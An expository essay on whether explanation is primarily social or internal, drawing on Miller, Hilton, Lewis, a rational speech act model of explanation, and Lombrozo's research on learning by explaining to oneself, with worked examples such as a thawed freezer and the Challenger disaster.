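# Is explanation for others or for oneself? Social and internal accounts of explanation, and what they imply for AI systems that explain themselves

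## What are the two views, and what are they disagreeing about?

An explanation answers the question of why something happened or is the way it is. Philosophers have mostly asked what such an answer must contain. Psychologists have asked what people are doing when they explain, and their work falls into two traditions. On the social account, explaining is an interaction in which one person, the explainer, gives another, the explainee, what the explainee needs in order to understand. On the internal account, explaining is a process inside a learner that reorganises or extends what the learner knows, whether or not anyone else is present. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because engineers now build systems that give reasons for their outputs, and they have to decide what those reasons should achieve and for whom.

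An everyday example illustrates most of what the two sides argue about. Ruth comes home after a weekend away and finds that the food in her freezer has thawed. The freezer is humming, and the oven clock is flashing, as it does when the electricity has gone off and come back. She concludes that there was a power cut and that her freezer, whose door has never shut tightly, warmed up while the power was off. Then she rings her friend Omar, who lives upstairs, and tells him what happened.

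### Three things called "explanation"

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 250 social science publications to find out what people expect of explanations, so that designers of AI systems could use the results. Psychologists had already distinguished explanation as a process from explanation as a product. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miller argues that there are two processes, one cognitive and one social, as well as the product.

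The cognitive process is what Ruth does in her kitchen before she picks up the phone. She looks for the causes of the thawed food, which philosophers call the explanandum, the thing to be explained. She then settles on a few of those causes as the explanans, the thing that does the explaining. Social psychologists call finding the causes "attribution". Miller treats it as only part of the job, because there are always far too many causes to mention and the explainer has to choose among them. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1986) lists the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the approaching car among the causes of a car crash. He then points out that the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother belongs to the causal history as well.

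Ruth did not see the power fail. She inferred it, by a kind of reasoning that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce named abduction: adopting a hypothesis because it would, if true, explain what one has observed. In *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* Peirce gives it a form, which in slightly altered words runs:

> Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
> If A were true, C would be expected.
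> So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

In Ruth's case, C is the thawed food and A is the power cut. Peirce says that abduction asserts its conclusion only as a conjecture, and Ruth might be wrong, since somebody may have unplugged the freezer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction* relays Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that an inference of this form does not lead to any new idea. The hypothesis A already appears in the second line, so the reasoner must have thought of it beforehand. The schema also doesn't deal with rival hypotheses, so later writers added a comparison, in which the reasoner accepts the hypothesis that best explains the data. Gilbert Harman named this version "inference to the best explanation". Miller's summary has four steps: noticing something unexpected, generating hypotheses, judging how plausible they are, and picking the best.

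The product is what Ruth has at the end of this, something she could write on a slip of paper. Miller defines it as an answer to a why-question. Why-questions usually imply an alternative, which he and others call the foil. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, says that every why-question has an implicit "rather than" in it. Suppose Ruth wonders why her food thawed this weekend rather than last weekend. The answer is the power cut, not the loose door, because the door was just as loose a week ago. Now suppose Omar, whose electricity also went off but whose food is still frozen, asks why her freezer thawed rather than his. The answer is then the door, because both freezers lost power. The same event, with the same causes, can therefore have different explanations depending on the foil. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that there is always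 a foil. They think that people also ask plain questions out of curiosity about how some fact fits into the world, and that contrastive questions typically arise when something unexpected has happened.

The telephone call is the social process. Miller describes it as transferring knowledge between explainer and explainee, generally so that the explainee has enough information to understand the causes of the event. Omar can know that there was a power cut, and repeat it, without understanding what happened. To understand, he has to grasp how the facts depend on one another well enough to answer new questions, such as whether the food would have survived a ten-minute cut, or whether a new door would have saved it.

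### The social account and the internal account

Everyone in this literature can agree that Ruth thought and then talked. The social account treats the talking as primary. Miller quotes Hilton's remark that "to explain" is a three-place predicate: someone explains something to someone. Hilton adds that people speak of giving explanations, but not of giving perceptions or memories. This is reasonable evidence about English, but it seems a weak argument about what explaining is, because we can also say that a detective has explained the clues without mentioning a listener.

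Lewis gives a fuller definition. His main thesis is that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, the web of causes that led up to it. Someone who has such information explains the event by trying to pass it on to someone else, normally someone who seems not to have it already (he allows for exceptions, such as exam answers). If the recipient understands and believes what he hears, he has the information too. *A New Dialectical Theory of Explanation* sets a still more demanding standard, defining a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding in a dialogue between someone who asks a why-question and someone who replies. By that definition, Ruth had not yet successfully explained anything while she stood alone in her kitchen.

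Not all philosophers have welcomed this emphasis. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) quotes the view that a philosopher of explanation may discuss the conventions of communication, but only as an astronomer might study distortion in the atmosphere, to get a clearer view of the stars.

In the internal account, the important part is the thinking, which may happen during the talking. Suppose the flashing clock showed 3:10 when Ruth came in at six, and she knows that it restarts from zero when the electricity returns. Halfway through her story, before Omar has said a word, she realises that the power must have come back shortly before three. She already had both facts but had never put them together. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2017) describes this kind of experience in *Learning By Thinking*. A person who explains something to herself, or to someone who gives no feedback,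 may gain an insight without new information, by rearranging what she already knew. Lombrozo calls this learning by thinking and contrasts it with learning from observation, which for her includes both what we see for ourselves and what other people tell us.

Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, calls the idea a paradox. In one sense the learner gains no new information, since she has only what is already in her mind, but in another she has learned, because she can now answer a question she could not answer before.

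Both accounts connect explaining with learning, but they differ over who learns. The social account focuses on what Omar learns, since he knew nothing about Ruth's freezer until she called, while the internal account focuses on what Ruth learns.

The two traditions have also studied different things, which makes their disagreement look larger than it is. Lombrozo's *The structure and function of explanations* (2006) reviews how people generate and judge explanations in their own reasoning, and explicitly leaves communication to other reviews. This choice of topic doesn't commit her to any view about conversation. Miller, by contrast, studies AI systems that explain decisions to people, so his subject necessarily includes a listener.

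Miller's view, then, is only partly a transfer theory. He lists among his main findings that explanations are social, "a transfer of knowledge" that takes place in a conversation or other interaction. But he also writes, citing Lombrozo, that "the primary function of explanation is to facilitate *learning*". That sentence is compatible with the transfer view, since an explainee who listens is also learning. He moves closer to the internal account when he reports, with approval, the claim that people who try to explain something and fail to find the correct explanation can still improve their understanding. In such cases, no knowledge passes from one person to another. He also allows that explainer and explainee may be the same person, and that someone who looks at a bare display of causes could use it to reach her own explanation, though he denies that presenting the display amounts to giving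 one.

Bertram Malle, a psychologist who studies how people explain behaviour, includes both views in one theory. As Miller summarises him, people ask for explanations for two reasons. They want to find meaning, by reconciling contradictions among the things they know. They also want to manage social interaction, by creating a shared meaning, changing what others believe or feel, or influencing what others do. According to Metapsychology's review of *How the Mind Explains Behavior*, Malle's book on the subject, his theory treats explanations themselves as both thoughts in our heads and verbal actions. Ruth has the first motive when she finds her freezer running but full of thawed food. If she later tells her landlord that the food spoiled because the door does not shut, she probably has the second, since the power cut was also a cause but mentioning it would not help her get a new door.

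### Four meanings of "primarily"

When we ask whether explanation is primarily for others or for oneself, "primarily" can mean at least four things. Much of the apparent conflict between the two views comes from confusing these meanings.

The question may be what counts as an explanation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes very different answers. For Carl Hempel, whose work in the 1940s began the modern debate, an explanation is an argument that derives the event from laws and starting conditions, and it doesn't require anyone to say or think it. For Peter Achinstein, writing in 1983, a person explains something only by uttering words with the intention of making it understandable. Some cognitive scientists regard explaining as purely mental and possibly even unconscious. In the encyclopedia's example, a father who hears a wail from the next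 room and rushes in has explained the sound as his daughter's cry. Achinstein's definition would not count this as explaining, because the father didn't say anything.

Lewis takes neither side. Following Sylvain Bromberger, he separates two senses of the noun "explanation". It can mean an act, in which case we can ask who gave it and how long it took, or a chunk of information, in which case we can ask whether anybody knows it. His example is Sherlock Holmes, who solves a crime and keeps the solution to himself. Lewis says that Holmes has explained the clues, and that what he did probably could not be called "an explanation", but the information he has given himself might be. This seems to be more a claim about how people use the word than a discovery about minds, so an experiment is unlikely to overturn it.

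What explaining is for is a separate question, and experiments do help answer it. Lombrozo finds it puzzling that people spend so much time on past events. Like many others, she answers that working out why something happened helps us predict and intervene later. Miller mentions other uses, such as persuading people and assigning blame, and observes that the explainer and the explainee may want different things. If people who explain with nobody listening learn more than people who do not explain, then explaining has at least one use that requires no audience. That would not show that this use is why people explain so often.

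"Primarily" can also refer to which form of explanation came first, in a child's life or in the history of the species. The answer may not settle what explaining does now, because a habit that began as silent problem-solving could now mostly serve conversation, and one that began in argument could have become a private method of study.

Finally, the two views have different standards for a good explanation. Miller reports Hilton's example of the Challenger space shuttle explosion. Oxygen in the atmosphere is a known cause and a faulty seal only a likely one, yet the seal is the better explanation because everyone who asks already takes the oxygen for granted. By this standard, a good explanation fills a gap in the explainee's knowledge. Lombrozo's standard is what the explanation allows the reasoner to do next. Explaining a forest fire by lightning picks out a feature that carries over to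 other fires and leaves out the minute the lightning struck, which does not. The same explanation can rate differently by the two standards. "Food in a freezer with a loose door does not last through a long power cut" is an excellent explanation for Ruth, who will have to live through the next power cut, but Omar needs only half of it if he just wants to know why dinner is off.

A person can consistently take the internal view on some of the four questions and the social view on others. For example, a psychologist could take the internal view that an explanation is fundamentally a mental representation and that its main use is learning. She could also take the social view that explaining began in argument between people and that the proper test of an explanation is whether the person who asked for it now understands.

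## How does explaining something to another person work?

When Ruth rang Omar, she had already worked out why her food had thawed, but she still had to decide what to tell him. Hilton's conversational model of explanation treats these as separate stages. In the diagnosis stage, a person looks for the account of the event most likely to be true. In the presentation stage, which Hilton also calls tuning, they use that account to answer the question someone has asked. Hilton illustrates both stages with the *New York Times* reports on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after launch in 1986.

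### From the diagnosis to the answer

The reporters had background facts, such as the shuttle's three main parts, and a few suspicious-looking facts, such as weak rubber seals in the booster rockets and a puff of smoke beside one rocket at lift-off. An explanation also needs a process that links such facts. According to Hilton, early hypotheses may be very vague. They may include a part but not what it did, or a process, such as a burn-through, but not where it happened. People then add detail and discard whatever doesn't fit, until one hypothesis seems most probable. In the Challenger case, the most probable hypothesis was that cold weather had stiffened the rubber, so that a seal failed and fire burned through it. The explosion followed about 70 seconds after lift-off.

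Hardly anyone who asks why Challenger exploded wants to hear all of this. Hilton argues that a good answer follows the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of cooperative conversation. It should be true or at least likely (quality), informative (quantity), relevant (relation) and clear (manner).

Clarity is the simplest of these. An explainer shouldn't say "O-rings" to someone who doesn't know that the term refers to the rubber seals. Relevance and informativeness also depend on what the listener already knows. Someone who knows nothing about rockets can't see what cold weather has to do with an explosion until they learn that the boosters had rubber seals and that rubber stiffens in the cold. Someone who has already read about the cold learns nothing from "because it was cold" and needs to hear about the seals.

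Even the truth of an explanation depends partly on the listener, because listeners fill in what the explainer leaves out. At one stage, people suspected that the cold had mattered because the blast at lift-off had thrown ice against the shuttle and pierced its skin. A listener who pictured this on hearing "because it was cold" would have come away with a false explanation, even though the statement was true.

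The maxims still leave several causes to choose from. The explainer narrows them down by comparing what happened with the foil, the alternative that the questioner has in mind, and mentions a cause that is present in one case and absent in the other. If the question is why Challenger exploded on this launch and not on earlier ones, Hilton's answer is the cold. If the question is about the design, and the foil is a shuttle that would have survived a cold morning, the answer is the seals. He points out that someone who answers "the cold" can still believe that the seals were a cause, and may well want engineers to redesign them.

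The same comparison rules out oxygen as the explanation, although oxygen is a more certain cause than the faulty seal. Oxygen was present at every other launch and would also have surrounded a better-designed shuttle, so it doesn't distinguish the explosion from either foil. But in a workshop that keeps oxygen out so that people can handle flammable metals safely, an air leak could be the right explanation of a fire.

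People often ask for an explanation without stating a foil. In their abnormal conditions focus model, Hilton and Ben Slugoski propose that people then compare the event with the normal case, an idea they took from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. Suppose a train crashes, and would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if the rail had not been bent. The train usually runs at that speed and with that load, so people call the bent rail "the" cause and treat the speed and weight as background.

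The choice of foil may also explain what psychologists had taken to be a bias. People tend to talk about the roommate when asked why a roommate chose chemistry, but about chemistry when asked why they chose it themselves. Hilton reports that Ann McGill greatly reduced this difference by adding the words "in particular", as in "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?" So at least some of the apparent bias came from people assuming a different foil for each question and answering sensibly.

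### Is a likelier explanation a better one?

Hilton argues that people will give up some certainty to get an explanation they can use, and takes the *New York Times*'s coverage of the Challenger disaster as evidence. The explanation "something about the booster rocket" was very likely to be true, but the newspaper spent a good deal of time narrowing it down, even though each more precise claim was less likely to be true than the vaguer one it replaced.

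He also reports experiments that separate the two qualities. In one scenario, borrowed from Einhorn and Hogarth, a factory worker has lung cancer and blames the factory, where the cancer rate is nine times that of comparable industries. After learning that he smoked heavily and had a family history of the disease, participants rated "because he worked in the factory" as less true, less informative, less relevant and worse as an explanation. In the other scenario, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. After learning that this was part of a routine test at a watch factory, participants believed just as firmly that the watch broke because the hammer hit it. But they rated that explanation as less informative, less relevant and less good, since every watch in the factory gets the same blow and most survive, which made a fault in the glass the better explanation.

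A theory that people simply prefer the most probable cause can't account for the watch result, because participants' opinion of the explanation fell while their belief in the cause stayed the same. Still, they were rating written sentences in two short stories, so the result doesn't come from people explaining things to each other.

Hilton applies the same idea to a finding by Leddo, Abelson and Gross. Asked why John went to a restaurant, people judged "John was hungry and had money in his pocket" to be a more likely explanation than "John had money in his pocket". This breaks a rule of probability, because two things can't both be true more often than one of them is. Hilton thinks people were partly judging how good the answer was, though he doesn't deny that probability matters too. Money is a poor answer by itself, since most people who eat out have some. Participants found the remark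 about money more informative and relevant when Hilton and a colleague told them beforehand that the person was hungry.

### Do explainers adapt to the listener?

A direct test has to give the explainer a listener and vary what that listener knows. Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in conversational context*, did this in two experiments. Participants read a police report about George, a boy charged with assault after a fight at school. The report covered both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Some participants believed that the partner already knew about George, some that the partner knew about the circumstances, and some that the partner knew about neither.

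In the first experiment, participants tended to mention the cause their partner didn't know about. They tended to cite the situation if the partner had read about George's character, and George if the partner knew the situation. The second experiment repeated this result and also showed that speakers change their explanation of the same event when the next person asking knows something different. So a person's explanation depends on what the listener already knows as well as on what she thinks caused the event.

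Speakers in such experiments may be responding only to what they themselves know. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that to show that shared knowledge affects speech, researchers must therefore hold the information constant and vary only whether it is shared. The George experiment seems to meet this requirement, since every participant read the same report. Telling a participant that her partner knew about George might also have made her think of him, but that would have made her more likely to mention him, and participants who were told this were less likely to do so.

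Slugoski and colleagues measured self-monitoring, the tendency to watch how one comes across and adjust to the company. To their surprise, people who scored high on it were no more likely than others to fit their explanation to their partner's knowledge, and may have been slightly less likely. This would make more sense if leaving out what the listener already knows were an ordinary habit of speech than if it were a social skill.

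Listeners differ in their interests as well as their knowledge. In *Telling what they want to know*, students explained cases of mass murder on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist. The students adjusted the causes they gave to what they thought would interest the researcher. Psychologists had long used similar questionnaires to find out what people think causes behaviour, so the finding suggests that some of those answers partly reflected who was asking.

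In these studies, participants received clear information about the listener. In ordinary life they would have to guess, and people can guess very badly. Newton (1990) asked people to tap out a well-known tune with a finger and estimate the chance that a listener would recognise it. The tappers expected half the listeners to succeed, but listeners identified only two tunes out of 150. Observers who knew the name of the tune but had never tapped or listened also guessed half, so the overconfidence seems to come from knowing the answer. Unlike the tappers, someone explaining the freezer can use words, but if she already understands it, she too has to imagine not knowing what she knows.

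Feedback from the listener probably helps. Galati and Brennan (2010) note that speakers normally shorten their wording when they refer to the same thing again, but shorten it much less when talking to a silent listener, an imaginary listener or a tape recorder. Hilton's model barely covers this, because it describes one question and one answer, whereas people often build an explanation together over several turns.

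### A formal model

Hilton's maxims can conflict, as when an explainer must give up precision to be brief, and he gives no rule for settling such conflicts. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, by Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard of Stanford, replaces the maxims with a single quantity, how much an explanation improves what the listener goes on to do. The paper's model is a rational speech act model, a type that treats conversation as people reasoning about one another's reasoning. It has a literal listener, a speaker who anticipates that listener, and a pragmatic listener who anticipates that speaker.

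The literal listener takes an answer at face value. He starts with a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be, given what he knows. He gives each one a probability. When he hears an answer, he crosses out every world in which it is false and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one:

> P(world | answer) is proportional to P(world) if the answer is true in that world, and is 0 otherwise.

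In the paper's example, Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan. Her friend Bob asks why, and she says she was in Rome. Bob knows that she would be tanned if she had been in Rome and it was sunny there, or if she had used a tanning salon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before he saw her Bob thought there was a 0.2 chance that she had been in Rome, a 0.7 chance that it was sunny there and a 0.1 chance that she had used a salon, all independent. Five of the eight combinations would give her a tan. Their probabilities add to 0.226, so when Bob sees the tan he divides each of them by 0.226.

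| In Rome? | Sunny there? | Salon? | Before seeing the tan | After seeing the tan | After "because I was in Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.126 | 0.558 | 0.90 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.10 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.056 | 0.248 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 0.024 | 0.106 | 0 |

Alice's answer leaves two possible worlds. It is false in the two worlds where she never went to Rome, and in the one where she went, it rained, and she got her tan from a salon, because there the trip did not cause the tan. The probability that it was sunny in Rome rises from about 0.87 to 1, although Alice didn't mention the weather. The probability that she used a salon falls from about 0.44 to 0.10, which was Bob's estimate before he saw her. He had suspected a salon because she was tanned, but the trip now explains the tan, so he no longer has that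 reason to suspect one.

As Hilton would expect, the effect of Alice's answer depends on what Bob already knows. If he knew that she had been in Rome, her answer would raise his probability of sun only from 0.96 to 1 and lower his probability of a salon only from 0.14 to 0.10. If he knew that it had rained in Rome all week, her answer would be false in every world he still considered possible, and he would have to doubt either her or the forecast.

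The speaker predicts how the literal listener will respond and picks her answer accordingly. The model gives the listener a set of actions and a reward for each action in each world. The speaker's score for an answer is the reward she can expect the listener to get after hearing it, minus a cost for length, obscurity and so on. She chooses answers with high scores more often:

> P(answer) is proportional to exp(β × [listener's expected reward − cost of the answer]).

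The number β measures how reliably she picks the best answer. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the answer with the highest score. The listener chooses his actions by a similar rule, with his own β. The cost term is one reason Alice says "I was in Rome" and leaves out the sunshine, which Bob can work out for himself.

Two answers can carry the same amount of information but differ in how useful they are to the listener. Suppose a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, whose own roof is thatched, asks Alice why. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: the thatch alone, the drought alone, both together, or either one. In fact, it takes both. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out exactly one possibility, but they affect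 Bob's decision about whether to replace his roof differently. Replacing it scores 0 whatever the truth is, while keeping it scores 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does. With his β set to 1, a literal Bob replaces the roof with probability 0.73 after hearing about the thatch, 0.58 after hearing about the drought, and 0.62 if he hears nothing. The true statement about the drought therefore makes him slightly less likely to make the better choice. This example depends on Bob sometimes choosing the worse option. With these rewards, a Bob who always chose the best option would replace his roof whatever Alice said, so she would have no reason to prefer either answer.

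The pragmatic listener asks why the speaker chose this answer over the others she could have given. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is a cause. He also forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and thinks there is an even chance that this matters too. While Charlie is out of the room, Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she has time to name one cause. Bob scores 1 for the right apology and −1 for the wrong one.

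Alice says, "Because you were late." A literal Bob already knew this, so he is still guessing and expects a reward of 0. A pragmatic Bob reasons that if the birthday had mattered, Alice would have mentioned it, since that would have told him what he needed to know. He concludes that Charlie has forgotten about the birthday or doesn't mind, apologises for being late, and gets a reward of 1.

We can now state what makes an explanation good in this model:

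> Goodness = expected reward after hearing the explanation − expected reward without it.

The goodness of Alice's answer is 1 − 0 = 1, although she told Bob something he already knew. An earlier formal definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl requires an explanation to cite something the listener doesn't already know, so it would exclude Alice's answer. According to Harding and colleagues, the usual preference for unknown causes results from trying to be useful, and it has exceptions.

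People often ask why something happened with no particular decision in mind. For these cases, the model uses a general-purpose task called a manipulation game. The listener imagines different ways things could have been and picks one factor to change. The listener scores in each case where changing that factor would change the outcome, and likelier cases count for more.

This game partly explains the preference for abnormal causes. Suppose a fire needs both thatch and drought, 20 per cent of houses have thatch, and there is a drought 70 per cent of the time. Changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so it scores 0.7, while changing the weather makes a difference only to thatched houses, so it scores 0.2. Alice should therefore name the thatch, the rarer cause. The same reasoning applies to Challenger. If we treat a faulty seal as rare and oxygen as always present,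 changing the seal would make a difference on every launch, but removing the oxygen would make a difference only on the few launches with a faulty seal.

If either cause is enough by itself, the result reverses. Changing the roof now matters only when there is no drought and scores 0.3, while changing the weather matters for every house without thatch and scores 0.8. Alice should therefore name the drought, the more common cause. Harding and colleagues cite several experiments in which people switch in this way, and a simple rule of citing whatever is abnormal would get these cases wrong. But the experiments came before the model, so it explains a pattern psychologists had already found and has not yet been shown to predict a new one.

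### Why "because" has to name a cause

A standard objection to theories of this sort is that if explaining is just telling people useful or surprising things, it is no different from making any other informative remark. The philosopher Wesley Salmon described a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. If someone knows that the pills prevent pregnancy but doesn't know that men can't get pregnant, hearing about the pills will make the man's failure to conceive less surprising. The pills don't explain it, but accounts on which explaining means reducing the listener's surprise, such as the one Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1980, seem to count them as an explanation.

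Harding and colleagues reply by building causation into the meaning of "because". In their model, "the tan is because of Rome" is true only in worlds where being in Rome was an actual cause of the tan. The pills did not cause the man's failure to become pregnant, so "because he takes the pill" is false, however much it would reassure an ignorant listener. When Alice says she is tanned because she was in Rome, Bob can rule out the world in which it rained there and she used a salon. He could not rule it out if she had only mentioned being in Rome, without offering it as the reason for her tan.

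This reply works, but it means that the listener's needs only determine which explanation is best among those that the causal facts make true. The account is therefore close to Lewis's view that explaining means passing on causal information, but it adds a precise theory of how to choose among true explanations.

The model may still have a problem with truth, because neither the speaker's rule nor the goodness formula contains a separate penalty for saying something false. A false answer usually scores badly because it leads the listener to do the wrong thing, but it can sometimes lead him to do the right thing. Suppose the power was off for three hours and some of the food in Omar's freezer has spoiled, but he will check it only if he believes the power was off all day. If Ruth tells him that her food thawed because of a day-long power cut, he will check, and the formula could rate her answer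 above the truth. Hilton would say that she had broken the maxim of quality. Harding and colleagues could presumably add a rule that speakers choose only among true answers, but this would be an extra assumption that does not follow from the listener's gain.

### When the listener is the speaker

The model doesn't show how a person could benefit from explaining something to herself. Suppose Ruth is both the speaker and the listener. The paper's examples assume that the speaker knows what the actual world is like, so Ruth already gives that world a probability of 1. Nothing she says can change her beliefs or what she does, so every explanation she could give herself has a goodness of zero. Assuming that she is uncertain doesn't help, because she is then uncertain about the same things as a listener, and telling herself what she already believes won't reduce her uncertainty.

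One easy exception is a note to one's future self. Ruth could tape a note to the freezer explaining that the door doesn't shut properly and that the food won't survive a long power cut. If she has forgotten this by next winter, the note will help her, and the model applies unchanged, because she will know less when she reads the note than she did when she wrote it.

During the phone call, Ruth worked out when the power had come back by combining two facts she already knew. This is harder to fit into the model, because its listeners have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. If Ruth were such a listener, she would have known the time before she spoke. To represent her discovery, the model would need a listener who hasn't yet put her beliefs together. Harding and colleagues do allow for limited minds by penalising messages that are harder to process, and they mention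 that inferences could be penalised too. But penalising inferences would only make the conclusion harder for Ruth to reach, and would not show why explaining led her to it.

They suggest that someone looking for an explanation on her own, such as a scientist analysing her own experiment, is instead trying to gain the ability to answer a why-question from a hypothetical listener with goals like hers. She need not be thinking of a listener or want to talk to one. They claim that to have found an explanation is to have this ability.

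This proposal makes finding an explanation depend on being able to put it into words that suit someone else. On this view, a mechanic who knows exactly why an engine stalls and can fix it, but can't describe the fault to anybody, is still looking for an explanation. That seems wrong to me, and some philosophers deny that explanation needs even a hypothetical audience. The proposal fits Ruth better, because after her phone call she could answer a question she couldn't have answered before, about when the power came back. But it doesn't explain how she gained that ability when Omar hadn't told her anything.

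## What does explaining do inside the person who explains?

Ruth's discovery about when the power came back is a case of learning by thinking. Since she had all the information before she spoke, it isn't obvious what was left for her to learn.

Lombrozo's answer is that a person can have everything she needs to reach a conclusion without having reached it. A driver may know that today is Wednesday and that she shouldn't use a certain car park on Wednesdays, and still not realise that she shouldn't use it today. To realise it, she has to think of both facts and combine them. Conclusions that take more steps are much harder to see. Suppose that everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and that a neighbour called Sarah loves Taylor Swift. Few people who accept these premises would foresee that they imply Donald Trump loves Kamala Harris. Sarah loves someone, so everyone loves Sarah, including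 Harris. Harris therefore loves someone too, so everyone loves Harris, including Trump.

Unlike the listener in Harding and colleagues' model, people can't draw every such conclusion as soon as they have the premises, and most of the conclusions would be useless to them. Lombrozo therefore proposes that minds with limited resources, human or artificial, put their knowledge into a usable form when a task requires it. She finds a similar idea in the playwright Heinrich von Kleist, who recommended talking as a way of producing thoughts. He wrote that at first it is only "a certain state of mind of ours that knows".

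This resolves the apparent paradox, but it applies to many kinds of thinking. To work out which way the last of three interlocking gears will turn, for example, most people picture the gears moving, and they learn the answer without explaining anything. So it remains unclear what explaining in particular does. Psychologists have suggested several mechanisms, and more than one may be at work at the same time.

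### Noticing what one doesn't understand

Trying to explain how something works can show people that they understand it less well than they thought. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood various devices, such as zips, then to explain how the devices worked, and then to rate their understanding again. Their second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

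Lombrozo calls this corrective learning, in which a learner recognises a flaw in what she already thinks. In generative learning, she constructs an idea she didn't have before. Corrective learning may not teach her anything about the subject itself. Someone who tries and fails to explain how a zip works has learned something useful, that she doesn't understand zips, but she still can't say how the slider joins the teeth.

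Sometimes correction does change what a person believes about the world. Lombrozo describes a study of the mistaken intuition that a moving object carries a force, or impetus, that keeps it going. Some of the study's thought experiments tended to bring out this intuition, and others the correct Newtonian one. Many participants had both, and they were less likely to make impetus judgments afterwards, presumably because they had noticed the contradiction and tried to remove it. Those participants were imagining rather than explaining, but explaining could have the same effect by bringing two incompatible beliefs into a single account.

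### Drawing conclusions that the material allows

In 1989, the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues studied how students used worked examples in physics. The students who were good at solving problems had spent more time explaining the examples to themselves than the weaker students had. Psychologists call the benefit of explaining things to oneself the self-explanation effect, but this finding does not establish that benefit, because able students may have more explanations to give.

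Chi and other colleagues followed this up in 1994 with an experiment in which eighth-graders, who are about 13, read a text on the circulatory system. They prompted one group to explain the material as they read and had the other group read the text twice. The students who explained learned more. *Allow Me to Explain* (Modrek and Lombrozo, 2024) reports that those with the highest and lowest scores on a standardised test made similar gains from explaining, of around 30 per cent.

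Explaining could help with such a text. A textbook may mention that a wall divides the heart into two sides but leave out what the wall is for. A student who has read that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other pumps it to the rest of the body can work out that the wall keeps the two supplies from mixing. She could do this without being asked, but she is more likely to do it if someone asks her to explain why the wall is there.

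But the students who explained also took longer, two hours and five minutes on average, compared with an hour and six minutes for those who read the text twice. Some of the extra learning may have come from the extra hour. Later researchers gave both groups equal time and still found that explaining helped, so time can't be the whole reason. Lombrozo adds that the benefits are largest for problems that require students to go beyond what they studied. That fits the idea that explainers draw extra inferences, since only spending longer with the text should mainly help students remember it.

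### Looking for a pattern that covers the case

Neither of these mechanisms is specific to explaining. A learner could also discover gaps by taking a test, or draw inferences because a teacher told her to. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, argue that explaining has a further effect because of what explanations are. They draw on philosophical theories that say we explain something by showing that it is an instance of a general pattern. If Bob has a cold because he caught a germ from someone, his cold is an instance of the pattern that people get ill when others pass germs to them. Some of these theories add that a pattern explains more when it unifies more observations. The germ pattern is a good one by this standard because it also covers many other facts about how diseases spread.

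If these theories are right about what people accept as an explanation, then anyone who tries to explain something has to look for a pattern that it falls under, and will prefer a pattern that covers more cases. Williams and Lombrozo call this the subsumptive constraints account, because the need to subsume the case under a pattern constrains what the explainer looks for. It would make sense of why explaining helps people with new problems in particular, since they can apply a general pattern they found in one problem to another.

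To test this, they showed people four each of two invented kinds of alien robot, called glorps and drents. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape sorted six of the eight robots correctly. A less obvious rule sorted all eight. Each robot's feet had a different shape, but all the glorps' feet were pointy and all the drents' feet were flat. If explaining makes people look for the broadest pattern, explainers should be more likely to find the rule about feet.

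In the first experiment, 150 people saw each robot with its label for 50 seconds. Half typed an explanation of why it might be a glorp or a drent, and half typed a description of it. Williams and Lombrozo then asked everyone how the two kinds differed. They ran two more experiments, comparing explaining with thinking aloud in one and with studying the robots in any way people liked in the other. In the think-aloud experiment, each person talked about only two robots, either two with typical body shapes or the two exceptions.

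| What the comparison group did | Explainers who found the foot rule | Others who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Described each robot | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| Thought aloud about two typical robots | 22 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Thought aloud about the two exceptions | 26 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Studied freely | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

The difference doesn't seem to come from looking harder at the feet, since people who described the robots mentioned feet more often than people who explained them. But describers tended to name the particular shape, such as a triangle, while explainers more often used words that could apply to several robots, such as "pointy". Explainers could also classify new robots whose feet had shapes they had never seen, so they had learned something more general than a list of foot shapes.

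Noticing that body shape had exceptions was also not enough to find the rule that did work. In the think-aloud experiment, a recording error left Williams and Lombrozo with usable answers about what participants had noticed from only some of them. Among those who had thought aloud about the exceptions, 16 of the 25 with usable answers had noticed that body shape didn't always work, but only 8 of the full group of 60 found the rule that did. It is less clear whether explaining the exceptions is better than explaining typical robots. The rule was found by 26 people who explained the exceptions and 22 who explained typical robots, and only some of the statistical tests favoured the exceptions.

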